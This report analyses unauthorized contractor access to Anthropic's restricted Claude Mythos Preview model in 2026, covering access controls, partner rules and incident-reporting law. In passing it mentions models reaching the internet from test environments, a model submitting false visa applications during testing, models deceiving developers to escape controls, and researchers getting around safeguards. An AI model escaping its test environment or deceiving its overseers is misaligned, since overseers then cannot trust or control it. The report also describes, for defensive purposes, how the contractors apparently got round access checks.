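Anthropic has said only that the tip came in April, but the access seems to have ended around April 21. Bloomberg described the use in the present tense that evening, and Anthropic said the access lasted roughly two weeks, which would also end on April 21 if it began at launch. The estimate could be off by a few days because the two-week figure is approximate and the contractors may have reached the model before its launch.

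On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access. He attributed this to Bloomberg, whose story was two days old, so his article is not evidence that the route was still open on the 23rd.

SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* described the breach as "contained within the third-party vendor environment", which readers could easily misread as meaning that the access was over. As SiliconANGLE reported it, Anthropic's assurance was about how far the activity had spread, not whether it had stopped.

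The 90 minutes it took to cancel the key came at the end of about two weeks of use. Noticing the contractors on their first day would have prevented nearly all of the access, far more than cancelling the key instantly would have. The quick cancellation is still to Anthropic's credit, because a company that depends on vendors' systems can take days just to find the person who can switch one off.

Speed can also do harm if responders skip steps. They should copy the access logs before changing anything, then cancel every key the flaw could have exposed, even those with no known misuse. They should also end open sessions, because some systems check a credential only when a user signs in, and then test that the old key and the old route both fail. Anthropic has not described how it closed the route, so its own statement is the only public evidence that it did. There is little reason to doubt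 that statement, since the company can easily test whether the route is closed.

### What happened to the vendors and contractors

Anthropic has not named the vendors, and there is no public record of whether it suspended any of them or what happened to the contractors.

Suspending a vendor makes most sense when the client doesn't know what the vendor has lost, as when Meta paused its work with Mercor. If Anthropic had already found the key and repaired the flaw, a suspension would have left many uninvolved people without work and made the route no safer. But a vendor that failed to notice its staff misusing a restricted model may have other problems, and a suspension gives it a strong reason to look for them. As a compromise, the client could let the vendor keep working on released models but withhold restricted ones until it has accounted for its staff's access.

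Anthropic can revoke a contractor's access to its models, but the vendor decides whether that person keeps their job. In April, The Next Web described the contractor in Bloomberg's story as currently employed. Investigators may want the contractor to stay employed for a short time, without access. They need the contractor's work computer, any saved model answers and the names of anyone who received the key, and someone who has just been fired has less reason to help.

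A contractor dismissed by one vendor might also apply to another. According to ai.rud.is, only the vendors had vetted the people who used Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The second vendor may hire the contractor without knowing about the dismissal unless Anthropic keeps its own list of people it has excluded and checks new accounts at every vendor against it.

### Changes to contractor access since April

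Closing the flaw is the only change Anthropic is publicly known to have tied to the April access. Anthropic made other changes at about the same time or later, but gave different reasons for them or none.

Anthropic's largest effort was a company-wide security drive that began in early April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post Anthropic published on August 31, attributes the drive to the company's judgment that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because well-resourced attackers would want Mythos. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Most teams had met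 their targets by early summer.

This drive started before Bloomberg's story, so the story can't have prompted it. It also concentrated on different systems from those the contractors used, since the contractors reached neither model weights nor customer data. In explaining a separate set of incidents from July, Anthropic concedes that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The April access fits the same pattern, in which Anthropic strengthened its own systems before those of outside companies.

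After those July incidents, in which models reached the internet from vendor-built tests, Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Most of these are meant to restrain the model, but one, keeping API keys outside the test environment, is directly relevant to contractors.

| Change | Date | Connection to the April access |
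|---|---|---|
| Anthropic closed the flaw that exposed the key | April 2026 | Anthropic describes this as its response |
| The gap in biological-weapons filters on contractors' traffic ended | April 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic reduced standing access and made internal services verify each other | From early April 2026 | None stated; the work began before Bloomberg's story |
| Anthropic set practices for outside evaluators, including where they keep keys | August 2026 | Later; Anthropic attributes them to the July incidents |

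The change to the filters is the hardest to classify. It affected the same platforms in the same month, so investigating the stolen key may have revealed the missing filters, but The Next Web treats the two as separate failures. The filters would have made the contractors' access to Mythos Preview less dangerous by blocking some of the worst requests, but they would not have prevented it.

Vendors' hiring may also have changed. Anthropic's admission about how easily an attacker could have got a job at a vendor covers only the time "before April 2026", which implies that something improved that month. Vendors may have started screening applicants better, or Anthropic may only have turned the filters on, which would have made a job at a vendor less useful to an attacker.

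Anthropic's published rules do not specify what vendors must now do. Version 3.4 of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. The table of contents lists sections on risk reports, external review and governance, but none on vendors or contractors. Anthropic may well set vendors' duties in private contracts that outsiders can't check.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described an incident, reported in October, in which AI agents reached the company's business systems through third-party software. The incident is sometimes relevant to discussions of Anthropic's outside suppliers, but it doesn't test these changes because it involved an outside company's product rather than an outside company's workers, as in April.

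### Checking who may use which model

Bloomberg's and Anthropic's accounts of the route differ, but in both, Mythos Preview responded to people who had no permission to use it. The most useful control is therefore one that makes the model refuse requests from unauthorized users.

A server that checks permissions on every request refuses access to any model the credential holder is not authorized to use, regardless of how they learned its address.

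Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, thought this check was missing. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes him as saying that users reached Mythos "reportedly by just changing a model name". If so, the system checked that the sender could use some Anthropic model, but not which one. This is plausible, because Bloomberg's source described a contractor who had permission to use other Anthropic models. But the source spoke of guessing an online location, and Fry didn't explain where the detail about a model name came from. Anthropic's later account also includes a flaw and a stolen key, so "just" was probably wrong.

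A check on every request can still fail if it identifies only the platform. Suppose 200 contractors use a data collection platform and five of them are assigned to Mythos Preview. If the platform sends everyone's requests with a single key, that key has to give access to Mythos Preview so that the five can work. Anyone who steals the key can then use the model too. To prevent this, the platform has to send each contractor's identity in a form the contractor can't forge, and the model's server has to reject requests that lack this identification.

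Such a system takes work to maintain. Contractors move between projects, and a list that is a day out of date can leave someone unable to work. Managers are then tempted to approve whole groups, such as "all evaluators", and the list soon stops restricting much. A new model can also inherit an older one's permissions, so everyone who could use the old model can use the new one at launch. Anthropic could guard against this by starting each restricted model with an empty list and testing access to the model with an ordinary contractor's key before launch. The route was already open when Mythos Preview launched, so a test that included the platform's keys would have had a good chance of revealing the problem.

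Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict, which would have stopped the guess that Bloomberg's source described. Someone trying a million addresses a second for two weeks would have practically no chance of finding one that includes 32 random letters and digits. Random addresses are also cheap and barely affect vendors' work.

However, the protection lasts only while the address stays secret. Addresses end up in instructions, configuration files and error messages, and every contractor assigned to the model needs the address. Anthropic can't withdraw it from one person without changing it for everyone. It is therefore reasonable to use a random address alongside a permission check, but not instead of one. Underhill also suggests limiting how many requests a user can send, which would slow down a long search but do little to stop people who know the format and need only a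 few guesses.

### Keys and separate systems

In April, IANS published diagnoses from four of its faculty members. Jeff Brown blamed a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials. The first two come from Bloomberg's story, but Brown assumed the shared credentials, and Anthropic later described a stolen key instead. Underhill had also written that the group did not exploit a traditional software vulnerability. Both relied on the only public account available in April, which did not mention the flaw.

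The difference matters because short-lived credentials would have limited the spread of access more reliably than they would have stopped the original contractors. Another IANS faculty member, Summer Fowler, recommended such credentials, along with logs that show which model each person used and strict separation of vendors' systems. If a key expires after an hour, a friend who receives a copy on Discord can use it for an hour at most. But the flaw stayed open for several weeks, so a contractor who knew how to exploit it might have collected a new key every hour.

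Giving each contractor an individual key also lets Anthropic cancel one person's key without interrupting everyone else. Expiring keys cause trouble for vendors, because an overnight evaluation will fail if its key expires at midnight. Vendors usually renew keys automatically to avoid this, but someone who takes over a contractor's account can then get the renewals too.

Anthropic's protections for model weights already include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and two-person approval for access to the weights, according to ai.rud.is. These measures make a model harder to copy, but they do not stop someone with a working key from using it.

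Keeping keys outside the working environment, as Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to do, matches its account of the April access more closely. A contractor's tool can send each request to an intermediary server, which adds the key and forwards the request. The contractor never handles the key, so they can't copy it. This setup takes some engineering effort, and everyone's work then depends on the server. It also fails if the server forwards requests for any model, because a contractor could then reach Mythos Preview without seeing a key.

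A stronger measure is to keep unreleased and restricted models off the systems that vendors use for ordinary work. A key stolen from a general data collection platform could not then be used to reach Mythos Preview. Underhill recommends such dedicated infrastructure for preview models, and Brown wanted companies to treat these models as some of their most valuable systems. The rule would have to include restricted models because Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview and was offering it to partners.

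Keeping restricted work on a separate system is probably the most expensive control for Anthropic's vendors, who need separate accounts and equipment. It also means fewer contractors can evaluate a model before its release, and finding faults early is one of the reasons to employ them. Separation fails when somebody connects the two systems for convenience, and it can't stop a contractor with a genuine assignment on the restricted system from misusing it. Giving contractors narrower tools could reduce that risk. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of people on Anthropic's feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Some of them might have needed only to rate a fixed set of answers.

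### Removing leavers and noticing misuse

Brown also advised removing contractors' access when they leave. This is sensible for a workforce that may change constantly, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the April access, because Hackread and The Next Web both described the contractor in Bloomberg's story as a current worker. Prompt removal takes little effort, but it depends on vendors reporting departures quickly, and a former contractor who kept a copy of a shared key can keep using it until somebody replaces it.

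Alerts would not have kept the contractors out either, but they could have cut two weeks of use to a day or less. Jake Williams, also of the IANS faculty, argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, "not having world class anomaly detection would be wildly irresponsible". The outside tip supports his claim that Anthropic had failed to detect the access. Williams also inferred that Anthropic was holding Mythos back mainly because it lacked the capacity to serve it, but that was speculation, since a company can sincerely believe a model is dangerous and still monitor its vendors badly.

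An alert on dangerous requests would probably have missed this group, which reportedly built simple websites to avoid detection. An alert on unusual behavior, such as a contractor working at odd hours or from a new place, might have caught the group, but it would also flag legitimate work. If 10,000 contractors work on a given day and the system wrongly flags one in 500, staff have 20 false alarms to investigate that day and 280 over two weeks. Reviewers who find nothing in the first 200 may not check the next one carefully.

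It is much easier to detect people using a model they aren't assigned to, because nobody has to judge what is unusual. Detection requires only an accurate list of assignments and a log that identifies who made each request. A system with that information should refuse the request as well as report it. Reporting is still useful because repeated refusals can reveal someone looking for a way in before they find one. Detection fails if a shared key hides the person's identity, or if a setting turns off the log, as happened with the biological-weapons filters on these platforms.

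The fourth IANS faculty member, Aaron Turner, described the unauthorized access as part of a longer series of security lapses at Anthropic. His examples included the loss of source code and the release of MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, without an authentication interface. These examples may be fair criticism of the company's habits, but they don't explain how contractors obtained a key or why that key gave access to Mythos Preview.

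## Access rules for Project Glasswing partners

Most of the access rules Anthropic has published since April apply to partners, not to vendors' contractors. The number of partners roughly quadrupled in June, and by October the published rules also covered partners' devices and background checks on their staff. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes other than the unauthorized access in April. The only published link to that access concerns a White House objection to an earlier expansion plan.

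| Date (2026) | Change for partners | Reason or cause, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Claude Mythos Preview | Defenders need a head start |
| June 2 | About 150 more may join if they meet security requirements | Attacks on their software could be catastrophic |
| June 9 | Partners can move to Mythos 5, with prompts kept for 30 days | Some attacks show up only across many requests |
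| June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5, then restores it | A US government order |
| September | Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Regulated customers objected to the 30-day rule |
| October 6 | Partners move to a tier with detailed security rules | More defenders need access suited to their work |

### The launch terms and the White House objection

Anthropic expected the roughly 50 original partners, 11 of them named at launch, to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice break-ins. After their free usage ended, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The launch post set no limit on how many employees could use the model and no rules for storing access keys, although partners' contracts may have covered these.

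Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations, but on April 29, eight days after Bloomberg's story, an administration official said the White House opposed the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without disrupting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding organizations were continuing (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

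The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* stated that the April access had made the government more anxious about expansion, but named no source for this. The claim is plausible, since officials reportedly worried about misuse as well as computing power. However, Lowenkron and Anderson mentioned the April access only as background and did not attribute this concern to the official. Even if the access did make officials more cautious, that doesn't show that it changed the rules for partners.

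### The June expansion

The June expansion was about twice the size of the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries would join, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had been lobbying Anthropic for access for two months.

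Anthropic called many of the new partners "vendors", meaning suppliers of widely used software, not the companies whose contractors work on its models.

Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic did not publish the requirements or say whether the first 50 partners had met the same ones. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) says they applied to "each member", while Anthropic mentioned them only for the new organizations. The requirements could have been in force since the launch, or they could have come out of the weeks of talks with partners and the US government before the expansion, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic had tightened its rules since April.

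### Mythos 5 and the 30-day rule

On June 9, Anthropic let everyone with access to Mythos Preview move to a successor, Mythos 5, at less than half the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards, so Anthropic initially offered it only to partners.

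Anthropic also began keeping prompts and answers from both models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously ruled this out. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attacks the rule is meant to catch, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one succeeds, or splitting a spying campaign into steps that look harmless on their own. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

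The rule filled a gap in the records of customers with zero data retention, but the contractors in April were not customers. The current list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* starts with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and does not include Mythos Preview, the model accessed in April.

### The June suspension

Partners had used Mythos 5 for three days when the US government barred foreign nationals from both new models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

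On June 26, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations, reportedly around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced the next day that it had restored access to both models. As of June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the remaining partners in the US and abroad.

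Anthropic attributes the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Albergotti's unnamed source also cited suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but did not connect it to the vendor route. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order did not affect any other Anthropic model, so Mythos Preview was exempt. That would be odd if the government had been responding to the April access.

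### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The 30-day rule was a problem for banks, law firms and other businesses that must strictly limit who sees their data. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. They send any alerts to the customer's own staff for review.

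Investigators could therefore still examine old prompts that Anthropic itself had not kept, provided the customer agreed and had not deleted them.

A thief could use a bank's access key for several days, sending requests that each look ordinary but together do not resemble the bank's work. Monitoring requests across days is more likely to catch this than a filter that checks each request separately. But because no Anthropic employee has to review the alert, stopping the thief may depend on how quickly the bank's staff respond.

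EFS will also cover Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the version released in November, lists 30-day retention as the default and EFS as compatible with zero retention. EFS was not yet available then, so Anthropic let eligible security customers who already had zero retention keep it in the meantime. This is a temporary weakness, because Anthropic has no stored traffic from those customers to search for patterns.

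Anthropic says it introduced EFS partly because business customers' credentials had been stolen. But the contractors' key in April did not come from a customer. Anthropic does not mention the April access in the announcement, and it designed EFS for customers' traffic, not for vendor environments.

### The October tiers

On October 6, Anthropic brought partners into a larger program for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its three tiers. Existing partners move to the top tier, Specialized Access, which is for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

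The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are far more specific than any the company had previously published for partners. An organization can have up to 25 approved users in the top tier. If it exceeds that limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it has 25 or fewer. Users need company accounts, managed devices and phishing-resistant sign-in. The organization must also run background checks and control outgoing network connections. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

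The rules on API keys are the most relevant to the unauthorized access in April. Applicants for the top tier must confirm that they replace API keys at least every seven days, and the setup instructions for Anthropic's own developer console require them to turn these keys off. A partner's employee would then have no long-lived key to copy and pass on. But organizations vouch for these controls themselves, so a careless one could confirm controls it doesn't fully follow.

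Anthropic set strict conditions for the top tier but opened Mythos models to far more people than in April. The lowest tier, Defense Access, has no default limit on users, and a verified individual with an ordinary paid subscription can apply. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days. Safeguards vary by tier, so these users have a more restricted version of the model than former Glasswing partners do.

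### Whether a leak was bound to happen

David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to the group made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is persuasive. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 percent. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 86 percent, even though each person is very reliable.

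Halving the number of users would lower the chance of a leak only to about 63 percent. Better security that cut each person's chance of leaking to 0.01 percent would lower the overall chance to about 18 percent, without removing anyone's access. Limiting each partner to 25 users helps less if there are many partners. With 200 partners, that would still allow 5,000 users, and at the original 0.1 percent chance per person, the overall chance of a leak would be more than 99 percent.

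But the assumption of independence matters a lot, because people in the same company share a sign-in system and rules, so they may all be exposed together or not at all. If the 2,000 users worked at 40 companies, and the only danger was a 0.1 percent chance of a company-wide failure at each, the chance of any leak would be about 4 percent, and a leak would expose 50 people's access at once. Lindner is right that risk tends to rise with the number of users, but whether a leak was "bound to happen" depends on figures nobody has published.

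The risk of a leak also has to be weighed against the flaws that defenders would leave unfixed without the model. By early June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 in its Firefox browser. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, denying defenders access would waste the short time they have to fix flaws before then. Lindner himself told Quiroz-Gutierrez that defenders who do not use AI have no chance of keeping up with attackers.

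The defensive case for admitting more organizations is weaker if partners find flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and patching flaws. When it launched a wider security effort in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Admitting more organizations is therefore most useful when they maintain the affected software and have staff to repair it.

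Anthropic can also give defenders the model's results without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's August post *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning tool that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. This approach is less flexible than direct access, and a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers, but a leaked account would expose much less than a leaked key to the model.

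The unauthorized access in April came through a vendor, so Lindner's reasoning may apply better to the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms than to partners' staff. Most of those 50,000 may never have been able to access Mythos Preview, but a few did access it.

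## Notifying partners, government users and regulators

Anthropic has not said which organizations, if any, it told privately about April's unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, and no partner or federal agency is publicly known to have acknowledged being notified. A California state bulletin of April 28 is the best evidence that an official body learned of the incident. It said that Anthropic had reported revoking the access. The main laws on reporting AI incidents probably didn't require Anthropic to tell a regulator, because they mostly concern serious harm or stolen model weights, and the reported facts involve neither.

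### Who had reason to be told

Partners had reason to ask whether the flaw that exposed the contractors' key had also exposed their own keys. They also needed to know whether the intruders could have read their prompts, which might describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their software. The answer to both questions was probably no, because the intruders got in through a system for contractors, but only Anthropic could check.

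The NSA, which reportedly used the model, had the same questions with more at stake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems to look for weaknesses. It is unclear whether those tests had begun by April.

Government testers needed to know that contractors had used a version of Mythos Preview without filters against biological weapons, because they could have helped Anthropic judge the danger. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly had the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability on a simulated network.

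Tech Brew relayed a report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads US civilian cyber defense, had no access to Mythos Preview and was not part of Project Glasswing. CISA therefore did not have its own use of the model to check, but it advises the operators of power grids and hospitals, who would want a warning if people outside the program had a powerful hacking tool.

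| Organization | Connection to Mythos Preview in April | Public evidence that Anthropic told it about the access |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partners | Users | None |
| NSA | Reported user | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Reported to have access | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tester | None |
| US Treasury | Seeking access | None |
| CISA | Reportedly had no access | None |
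| House Homeland Security Committee | Oversees civilian cyber defense | Anthropic briefed its staff on April 23, reportedly about the models |
| California Cybersecurity Integration Center | Warns state and local bodies about threats | Its bulletin relays a report from Anthropic, by an unknown route |

Bloomberg's April 24 editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) credited Anthropic with briefing the government about the model, and the company had met White House officials on April 16. Those contacts would have made it easy to notify the government of the unauthorized access, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic did so.

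### The California bulletin

California's cybersecurity center published *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) a week after Bloomberg's story. It told public bodies in the state that, according to press reports, three people had gained unauthorized access to the model. It added that "Anthropic reports that the unauthorized access has been revoked" and that the company reported no other concerns about access control.

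This goes well beyond the sentence Anthropic gave reporters on April 21. Revoking access implies that someone had it, so if the bulletin is accurate, Anthropic was acknowledging the access to somebody by April 28, though it did not do so publicly until August 14. The bulletin also supports Anthropic's later claim that it closed the route quickly.

It is unclear whether Anthropic told the center this directly or the center relied on someone else's account. The sources listed in the center's bulletin include Anthropic's description of the model, a Reuters story about the access, and material from the security companies Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, but no letter or call from Anthropic. The bulletin also misdates the model's launch to April 14 instead of April 7, so the center did not check everything carefully.

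The assurance of "no other access control concerns" is also hard to interpret. Anthropic said in August that the contractors had used several models. The company may not have known that in April, or it may have meant only that it had found no second route of access.

The bulletin lists a state web page for reporting AI safety incidents among general resources, next to the FBI's address for reporting cybercrime. The listing therefore probably does not mean that Anthropic had filed a formal report. California also keeps such reports confidential, so a public bulletin would be unlikely to reveal one.

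### Reactions to the access and to the model

The California center also gave the clearest official reaction to the unauthorized access itself. It wrote that the episode did not change its view of what the model could do, but that vendor portals and preview environments were now "part of the risk picture". Few other officials made this sensible distinction publicly, and most were reacting to the model's abilities.

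Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on April 23, two days after Bloomberg's story. A committee aide said the briefings covered recent developments in AI models and what they meant for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). They also covered a White House memo about Chinese companies copying American models. Anthropic called its briefing part of its regular contact with Congress. Neither the aide nor Anthropic mentioned the unauthorized access, though staff may well have asked about it, since it was in the news that week.

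In May, members of the House Homeland Security Committee had their own closed-door briefing. A committee aide told CyberScoop that it included a live demonstration of Mythos and showed why federal agencies needed advanced American models to find flaws before foreign adversaries did. Democrats on the committee also asked for a classified briefing. In June, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, drew the same lesson from the demonstration. "We need access to these frontier models to be able to protect our systems," he said in remarks published by the committee. The published remarks are about access to the model and do not address its security or how Anthropic lost control of it for two weeks.

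Financial regulators were also mainly worried about what Mythos could do to banks. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had warned bank executives about the model within hours of its launch, two weeks before anyone outside the group is known to have heard of the access. Australia's banking regulator met with banks about the model. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic's policy of limiting access to it, which is not a judgment of how well Anthropic enforced that policy.

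### What the reporting laws required

Three laws deal specifically with incidents involving the most capable AI models. The dates in the table count from April 21, when Anthropic certainly knew of the allegation. The legal deadlines could run from an earlier date if the outside tip arrived before then, or from a later one if Anthropic needed time to confirm it.

| Law | Status in April 2026 | Relevant deadline | Did the reported facts require a report? |
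|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or May 6 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties in force since August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or April 26 | Probably not, but arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or April 24 | No |

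#### California

SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, and Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names Anthropic among them. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarizes three kinds of incident:

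- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury

The statute adds a fourth case, in which a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

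The April access fails the first test for two reasons, either of which is enough. Nobody is reported to have been hurt, and the contractors only sent requests to a model that Anthropic was running. Anthropic says nobody took the weights. A lawyer could argue that each request counts as access to the weights because it uses them, but then any misuse of a chatbot would count as access to its weights.

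The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher still: the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If Bloomberg's source was right that the model was used to build simple websites, that use fell far below this threshold. If Anthropic's logs had shown that the model helped with an attack that caused harm on that scale, the 15 days would have run from the discovery of that harm.

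SB 53 therefore covers the consequences of a failed safeguard, but usually not the failure itself. The April access raised the chance of a catastrophe, but under these definitions Anthropic did not have to report it unless somebody was harmed. The bar is high because an office that receives a report about every misused key may overlook the serious ones. But it also means that California could learn of a near miss from the news rather than from the company.

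Two other parts of the law are more relevant. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Contractors' evaluation work might count as internal use, so Anthropic may have discussed the missing filters or the access in those summaries. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Anthropic's April statement probably did not break this rule because the company said only that it was investigating.

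The public can't check whether Anthropic filed an incident report with the state anyway, so the lack of a public report is not evidence that it didn't. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only a yearly summary without names.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Based on the reported facts, the April access caused none of these.

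The case for reporting is stronger under the code of practice, which Anthropic has signed. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and it sets reporting deadlines for different kinds of incident. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. A stolen key that gives access to a restricted hacking model is arguably a serious breach even if no weights are taken. Against this, the code exists to carry out the Act, which covers only incidents that cause harm. The example of stolen weights also suggests a more lasting breach than two weeks of use.

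It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview fell within the Act's territorial scope. The Act applies to models that a company supplies for use in the EU, even free of charge. Most of the organizations with access in April have not been named, and some American partners have large European offices. If none of them used the model in Europe, Anthropic could argue that it had not yet put it on the European market.

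Even if Anthropic owed a report by April 26, the Commission could not yet have fined it for missing the deadline. A cautious company in that position would probably have sent a short notice saying it was unsure whether the rule applied. Such a notice takes little effort, and the AI Office can decide what to do with it.

#### New York

New York's legislature came closest to writing a rule for this case. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a possible safety incident, separately from the theft of model weights. Developers would have had to report such use within 72 hours, but only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people.

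Under that version, Anthropic and a regulator would have disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic could have said that websites built by hobbyists showed no added risk, and the regulator could have answered that the contractors had proved that unapproved people could use a dangerous model. The regulator would have had a good case, especially after learning that the biological filters were off.

New York's reporting requirement was not yet in force in April 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated amendments that moved its starting date to January 1, 2027, and brought its definition of a reportable incident close to California's. Even after that date, a case like the one in April would probably not be reportable in New York.

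#### Other duties

General breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data. Anthropic says nobody reached customer data. If so, those laws would not have required it to notify customers. American companies with listed shares must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, its shares had no public market before the offering, so that rule did not apply in April.

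The federal government took a firmer line in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted false visa applications during testing. A White House task force on advanced AI told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this mandatory but did not define an incident or name a penalty. Its wording is broad enough to cover people misusing a model, although the cases that prompted it involved models acting on their own. The mandate came almost six months after the unauthorized access, so it did not affect Anthropic's obligations in April.

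### What contracts may have required

A contract can require notice where no law does. Business customers commonly require a software supplier to tell them within a fixed time, often 24 to 72 hours, if somebody gains unauthorized access to their data. Such a clause would not cover the April access if Anthropic is right that no customer data was involved. Some customers also ask for notice of any serious security incident that affects the service they use, and that clause might cover it.

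Government contracts are often stricter. The Pentagon's standard clause gives contractors 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect protected defense information or the systems that hold it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but nobody has published the agreement covering its use of Mythos, so it is unclear whether the clause applied. Even if it did, it probably wouldn't cover a vendor environment that held no defense information.

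Anthropic's notification terms with partners and agencies are not public. One part of the partners' agreements became public in May, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that non-disclosure agreements stopped partners from warning other organizations about software flaws they had found with Mythos. Gottheimer's office (2026) later announced that Anthropic had allowed partners to share urgent threats with trusted organizations. His letter concerned software flaws, not incidents at Anthropic, but a partner bound to secrecy about the program might also have been unable to mention receiving a notice, so the partners' silence is weak evidence that they were not notified.

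### Telling people without a legal duty

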